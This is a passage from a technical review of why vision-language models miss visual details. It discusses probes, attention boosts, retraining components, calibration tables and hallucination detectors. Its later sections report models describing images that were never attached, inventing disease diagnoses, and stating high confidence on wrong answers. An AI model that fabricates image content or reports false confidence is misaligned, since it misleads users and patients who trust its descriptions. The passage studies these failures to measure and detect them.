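Increasing attention to an object adds no information about the image, because the encoder and projector compute the same visual tokens and only their weight in the language model changes. If the new answer is right, and not by luck, the tokens must have contained some of the evidence. In principle, the attention test is therefore much better than a crop at separating utilization failures from representation failures.

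Veikherman and colleagues took the errors they had classified with their probe and increased, at every layer, the attention from each text token to the visual tokens inside the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence of the right answer, and 12% of the others. In one example, the model's answer changed from "wood" to the correct "glass".

The difference supports the classification, but a single correction is weak evidence of where the fault lay. If detected and undetected evidence are equally likely beforehand, a correction raises the probability of detected evidence to 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.12) = 68%, and a failure to correct the answer lowers it only to 46%. Most errors with detected evidence remained after the intervention, so either attention was seldom the whole problem or this way of increasing it was too crude.

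In the 12% of cases, the probe may have missed evidence that was there, or the change in attention may have replaced a wrong guess with a lucky one, since the question lists the possible answers. Increasing attention to a random region of the same size would show how often luck alone corrects an answer. The paper describes the method as a proof of concept because it requires someone to mark the object first.

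### Retraining one component

Fine-tuning a single component seems a more direct test of where the fault lies. In *Position* (first released as *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*), Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used images that people read easily but models do not, such as text hidden in the shapes of a picture. They fine-tuned the vision encoder, the projector and the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately. Training the encoder quickly improved performance, but training the language model or adding worked examples to the prompt did not help.

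Training the encoder may have helped for either of two reasons. Its original features may have lacked the hidden text, or they may have contained it in a form that the language model couldn't use. Training can fix either problem by changing the encoder's output. Training the language model didn't help, which makes the first explanation more likely, because the model should have learned to use any evidence that was easy to extract.

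They also found that shrinking the images made some of the hidden text easier for models to read. Shrinking can't add information, so the text must already have been present in the full-size pixels. Shrinking may help because it fits more of each large letter into a single patch.

The later version of the paper attributes much of the failure to the projector, which maps visual features into the language model's space. The training result doesn't support the idea that the projector was a strict limit. If only the encoder's weights changed, the old projector could pass on the visual evidence once the encoder supplied it in a suitable form.

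A failed attempt at training can also mislead. *HueManity* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on 500 images of two characters hidden in coloured dots, as in a colour blindness test. Accuracy stayed at 0%, which the authors attribute to the architecture. But the same training lowered accuracy on plain images of the characters from 80% to 0%. The training must have damaged the model's ability to read characters, so its failure on the dots can't show that the evidence was missing.

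For other tasks, the fault seems to lie in other components. Fu and colleagues got their largest gains on most tasks by training the language model, and LLaVA learned to name rare classes when Zhang, Unell and colleagues trained only its projector. These results are compatible because matching marked points, naming snakes and reading hidden text can fail in different parts of the model. Since success from training one component is limited evidence of where the fault lay, a researcher also needs to train the other components on the same data, check that each can still do easier tasks, and probe the original features.

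### Replacing or combining encoders

Replacing an encoder changes many things at once, including the resolution, the training data and how easily a language model can learn from the features. Ghosh and colleagues found that a better encoder helped less when they skipped the first stage of training, so its benefit depended partly on what the rest of the model had learned. Scores also rose when they kept the original encoder and used a better language model, so the gain from a new encoder doesn't show that the old one alone was at fault.

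Yoon and colleagues note that many developers have improved their models by using a stronger encoder or several encoders. A second encoder can supply details that the first one lost, but it also adds parameters and gives the language model another version of details it already had. To find out which of these explains an improvement, a researcher could train a control model that receives the first encoder's features twice and has the same number of added parameters. If the model with the second encoder outperforms this control on a particular distinction, and a strong probe can't find that distinction in the first encoder's patch features, the original errors probably came from a representation failure.

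### Aligning features during training

The remaining repair tries to preserve visual detail inside the language model. Yoon and colleagues found that the vectors at the image positions in LLaVA become much less similar to CLIP's patch features after the early layers. They tried two ways to counter this. One adds the visual tokens again at layer 16 of 32. The other, which they call visual representation alignment, adds a second term to the training loss:

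L = L_text − (λ/N) Σ_i sim(P(e_i), z_i).

Here e_i is the language model's vector at image position i in layer 16, z_i is the encoder's feature for the same patch, P is a small trained network that maps e_i to z_i, and sim is cosine similarity. The loss falls when P can approximate z_i from e_i, and λ sets how heavily this is weighted.

Both methods improved most benchmark scores, and alignment did better. Neither provides any detail that CLIP's patch features lacked, so the original model must have been losing or failing to use some of what it received. But on MMVP, the benchmark of image pairs that CLIP confuses, scores rose very little or fell slightly. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had inherited CLIP's limitations.

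They then used features from DINOv2 as the target z_i. The final method, VIRAL, improved scores on all their benchmarks, by an average of 9.4% over the baseline. DINOv2 is used only in training. When the finished model answers a question, it receives the image through the same frozen CLIP encoder as before, so any distinction it newly makes between two images must already have been in CLIP's patch features. Where the model had previously failed to make such a distinction, training with DINOv2 corrected a utilization failure, although they describe the method as adding visual knowledge from DINOv2.

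## What models say about objects they never represented

If no vector contains a trace of the warning sign, the language model still has to answer. A user who asks what the sign in the harbour photograph says could get any of four kinds of reply:

- The model admits that it can't make out a sign.
- It leaves the sign out and describes the boats and the quay.
- It guesses from the setting that the sign probably warns of deep water.
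- It describes a red triangle with a white border and the words "Danger: deep water".

Only the first reply alerts the user that something is missing. An omission is easy to overlook because every sentence about the boats may be true. The guess and the detailed description may be right, since many quays have such signs.

All four replies can also occur when the vectors do represent the sign. A model may reply that it can't read a sign even when a probe can easily decode the text from the vectors, and any short description leaves out most of what the model has represented.

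### Guessing and overriding

A model that guesses wrong because it has no evidence about an object shows a representation failure, while a model that has the evidence but gives a familiar answer that contradicts it shows a utilization failure. A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence must be to outweigh the familiar answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a shoe from a brand whose logo has three stripes, but someone has added a fourth. From the brand alone, the model favours "three" over "four" by 99 to 1. The evidence in the vectors should change these odds as follows:

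odds after looking = odds before looking × P(vectors | three stripes) / P(vectors | four stripes).

If the vectors are the same for three and four stripes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and "three" keeps its 99% probability. If the vectors are nine times as likely with four stripes, the odds fall to 11 to 1, and "three" is still the best answer at 92%. If the vectors are 10,000 times as likely with four stripes, the best answer is "four", and a model that answers "three" has overridden the evidence in its vectors.

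The user reads "three" in every case. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because it can write "I count three stripes" whether or not it has counted anything. Telling the cases apart again requires edited photographs and probes.

### Stated confidence after a detail is lost

Each of Vohra and Xu's 601 multiple-choice questions included the option that the image does not show enough detail to tell. The models also reported their confidence out of 100, and scores of 70 or more counted as high. The table covers the questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photo.

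| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Claude and Gemini models were about equally likely to answer that they didn't know. When they chose a wrong answer, the Claude models usually reported low confidence and the Gemini models never did.

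This makes Claude's reply a useful signal for when to zoom. If software sends the whole photo first and adds tiles only after an unsure reply, accuracy is 72.4% for Haiku and 82.9% for Sonnet. Both are within 1.4 points of the accuracy from tiling every photo, using 62 to 70% of the image tokens. With Gemini, the same method is 2.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than tiling every photo, because Gemini answers confidently about many of the lost details.

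These percentages depend on how the questions were selected. The table excludes questions that a model guessed correctly from the whole photo, so it can't be used to measure how often models guess when a detail is lost. Some of the errors may also be utilization failures, since tiles helped even when Claude had received the photo at full size. A confidence of 70 may not mean the same thing for both vendors' models. A model that states high confidence in nearly every answer would produce the last column without having judged the photo.

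### Codes too small to read

The models behaved differently in the eye exam. Vohra and Xu had expected confident answers even for codes far too small to read, so they examined the images in which the letters reached the model at less than half its readable size. They counted an answer as confident if the model called the code readable or stated a confidence of at least 70.

By this count, Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol were confident in 98% of their answers, but all of those confident answers reported that the code was unreadable. The other five models, including both Gemini models, were confident in 0 to 14% of their answers. Claims to have read an erased code were therefore rare for every model, and Sonnet and Sol made none.

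Vohra and Xu believe that the answer format explains much of the contrast with the photos. A blind guess is right about once in five million tries for a five-character code, but a quarter of the time for a question with four possible answers. The options also give the model something plausible to choose.

The images also differ, because a tiny code leaves the model a sign of text it can't read, a grey smudge on a white label inside a red ring, while an object that has vanished from a street scene leaves no such mark. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could offer five codes as options in the eye exam and ask the photo questions without any options. If Gemini then gave confident answers about unreadable codes and cautious ones about photos, the format would be the main cause. The format can't explain why Claude and Gemini differ on the photos, because both received the same questions.

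### Confidence on damaged medical images

Confidence can also be measured without asking for it. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, asked 40 models multiple-choice questions about medical images such as CT and MRI scans, and repeated each question ten times. If p_i is the share of the repetitions in which a model chose option i, out of K options, its confidence is

C = 1 + Σ_i p_i log p_i / log K.

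Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. With four options, an even split between two of them gives 0.5, and a split of seven, one, one and one gives 0.32. The researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence and call a model overconfident if the result is positive.

They used 18 kinds of damage, such as noise, motion blur and the streaks that appear when a CT scanner takes too few measurements. Three radiologists set two levels for each kind. At the milder level, the features needed for the diagnosis stayed intact, and at the stronger level, the diagnosis was difficult but still possible.

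All the models were overconfident on clean images, and more so as the damage increased. Averaged over the models and both levels of damage, accuracy fell by only 3.0 to 3.6 points, depending on how the questions are grouped, though the paper describes this loss as a collapse. Accuracy fell faster between the two levels of damage than between clean and mildly damaged images.

The measure is not a probability, but this doesn't undermine the finding of overconfidence. With four options, C never exceeds the share of the most common answer, so it tends to understate how sure a model is. A larger problem is that agreement can come from a default answer as well as from evidence. A model that answers "normal" to every chest X-ray has a confidence of 1 on all of them, including those it can't interpret.

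The study also does not test what models do when the evidence has disappeared from the image, because the radiologists removed any question for which the damage had destroyed the necessary features. The remaining errors arose in the encoder or later, and the models' repeated answers were too weak a warning sign of them.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

The clearest case of missing evidence is a question about an image that the user never attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such questions in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt. They distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which add false details to a real task, because in a mirage the model also invents the input.

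The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The descriptions included specific number plates, expiry dates and brain nodules.

The invented diagnoses also leaned toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may therefore report skin cancer without any evidence.

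Mirages can also be correct. The researchers ran four models on six benchmarks without the images and divided each score by the same model's score with the images. The average ratio was 70 to 80%. This ratio overstates what the models inferred from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them on a test with four options, the ratio is 75%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives 20/35, or 57%.

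The text of a question can reveal a great deal about the answer. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, although it could not process images. A fluent account of visible features is therefore very weak evidence that a model represented them.

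GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. They suggest that explicit guessing makes a model more conservative than acting as if an image were present. That is possible, but the difference in accuracy doesn't show why it happened. It shows that wording affects how a model answers without evidence. The high mirage rates therefore don't contradict the results of Vohra and Xu, whose models had the option to admit ignorance on every photo question.

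### Prior knowledge against visible evidence

The four-striped shoe comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* by Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025). They altered images of familiar things, giving birds a third leg, flags an extra star and chessboards an extra row. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

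All five models answered every identification and counting question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their counting accuracy averaged 17%, and it was about 1% for the three-legged birds. The familiar number accounted for 76% of all answers, so the errors were not random miscounts.

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models recognised the animals and brands, but not that they could count the legs or stripes. A model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without looking at its legs, and would then score 100% on normal chickens and 0% on three-legged ones. The errors could therefore be guesses by models that never represented the number of legs.

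Other results suggest that much of the evidence was available. Changing the image size between 384 and 1,152 pixels made little difference, so resizing probably did not erase that evidence. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points without changing the pixels of the altered object. In the cases that improved, those pixels were sufficient, and the surroundings had pushed the models toward the familiar answer. This could have happened in the encoder or the language model, and outsiders can't probe these five models to find out which.

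Adding the subject's name to the altered image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. The name doesn't change the stripes, so the additional errors come from the association with the word.

Models can also get the familiar answer from the image itself. In one test, all but one cell of a grid followed a regular pattern of dots or strokes, and for that cell the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. For the same reason, models may misreport a small object that breaks the pattern around it, even if they have no prior knowledge about the object.

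### Predicting an error before the answer

A model's internal vectors might reveal whether it had the evidence, even if its words don't. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model writes anything. They ran eight open models on 10,000 questions and saved three kinds of vector: the average of the patch features, the language model's vector at the last visual token, and its vector at the last token of the question. They had GPT-4 judge whether each answer contained a hallucination, then trained a small neural network on each kind of vector to predict GPT-4's judgment.

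The score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen acceptable answer, so guessing gives 0.5. In the final layer, the vector at the end of the question scored 0.87 on average and up to 0.93. The last visual token and the averaged patch features each scored 0.69.

These detectors clearly predict errors, but errors don't always come from missing evidence. GPT-4 labelled an answer as wrong if it contradicted the reference, whether the model had lost the object, ignored it or lacked a fact about it. The questions also came from six benchmarks of very different difficulty, with hallucination rates from 6% to 47% depending on the subject, so a detector can score well by recognising hard questions. If half the questions were hard, with 40% wrong answers, and half were easy, with 10%, a detector that recognised only which half a question belonged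 to would score 0.70.

Two details suggest that the detectors rely partly on such differences. The detector that used averaged patch features scored 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although those features contain nothing about the question. Whether an image lacks the necessary evidence depends on what the user asks, so this detector must have learned which images tend to come with errors. For three of the models, the detector that used the vector at the end of the question scored 0.86 in the first layer, before the model had done much to relate the question to the image.

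However, the detectors also worked within single subjects, scoring 0.86 on questions about attributes and on reading text. They scored lower (0.69) on questions about famous people, landmarks and general knowledge, where errors less often come from a lost detail. The detectors may therefore be partly picking up failures of perception.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an answer relies on the image. It trains probes on two open models to recognise mirage behaviour from vectors computed with the image present. Linear probes succeeded and outperformed a text-only classifier, but that classifier treats words as independent clues, so a stronger text model might close some of the gap. The results also fit two kinds of mirage. In one, the model behaves as though its vectors contained visual content that the image doesn't support, and in the other it answers from patterns in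 the text.

Edited photographs would give a sharper test of any such detector. A researcher could ask the model to read the harbour sign, once with the sign legible and once after shrinking it until the letters disappear, and also ask a hard question about the legible sign, such as which regulation requires it. A detector of missing evidence should flag only the shrunken version. If it also flags the hard question, software can still use it to decide when to pass a question to a person, but not when to zoom in.
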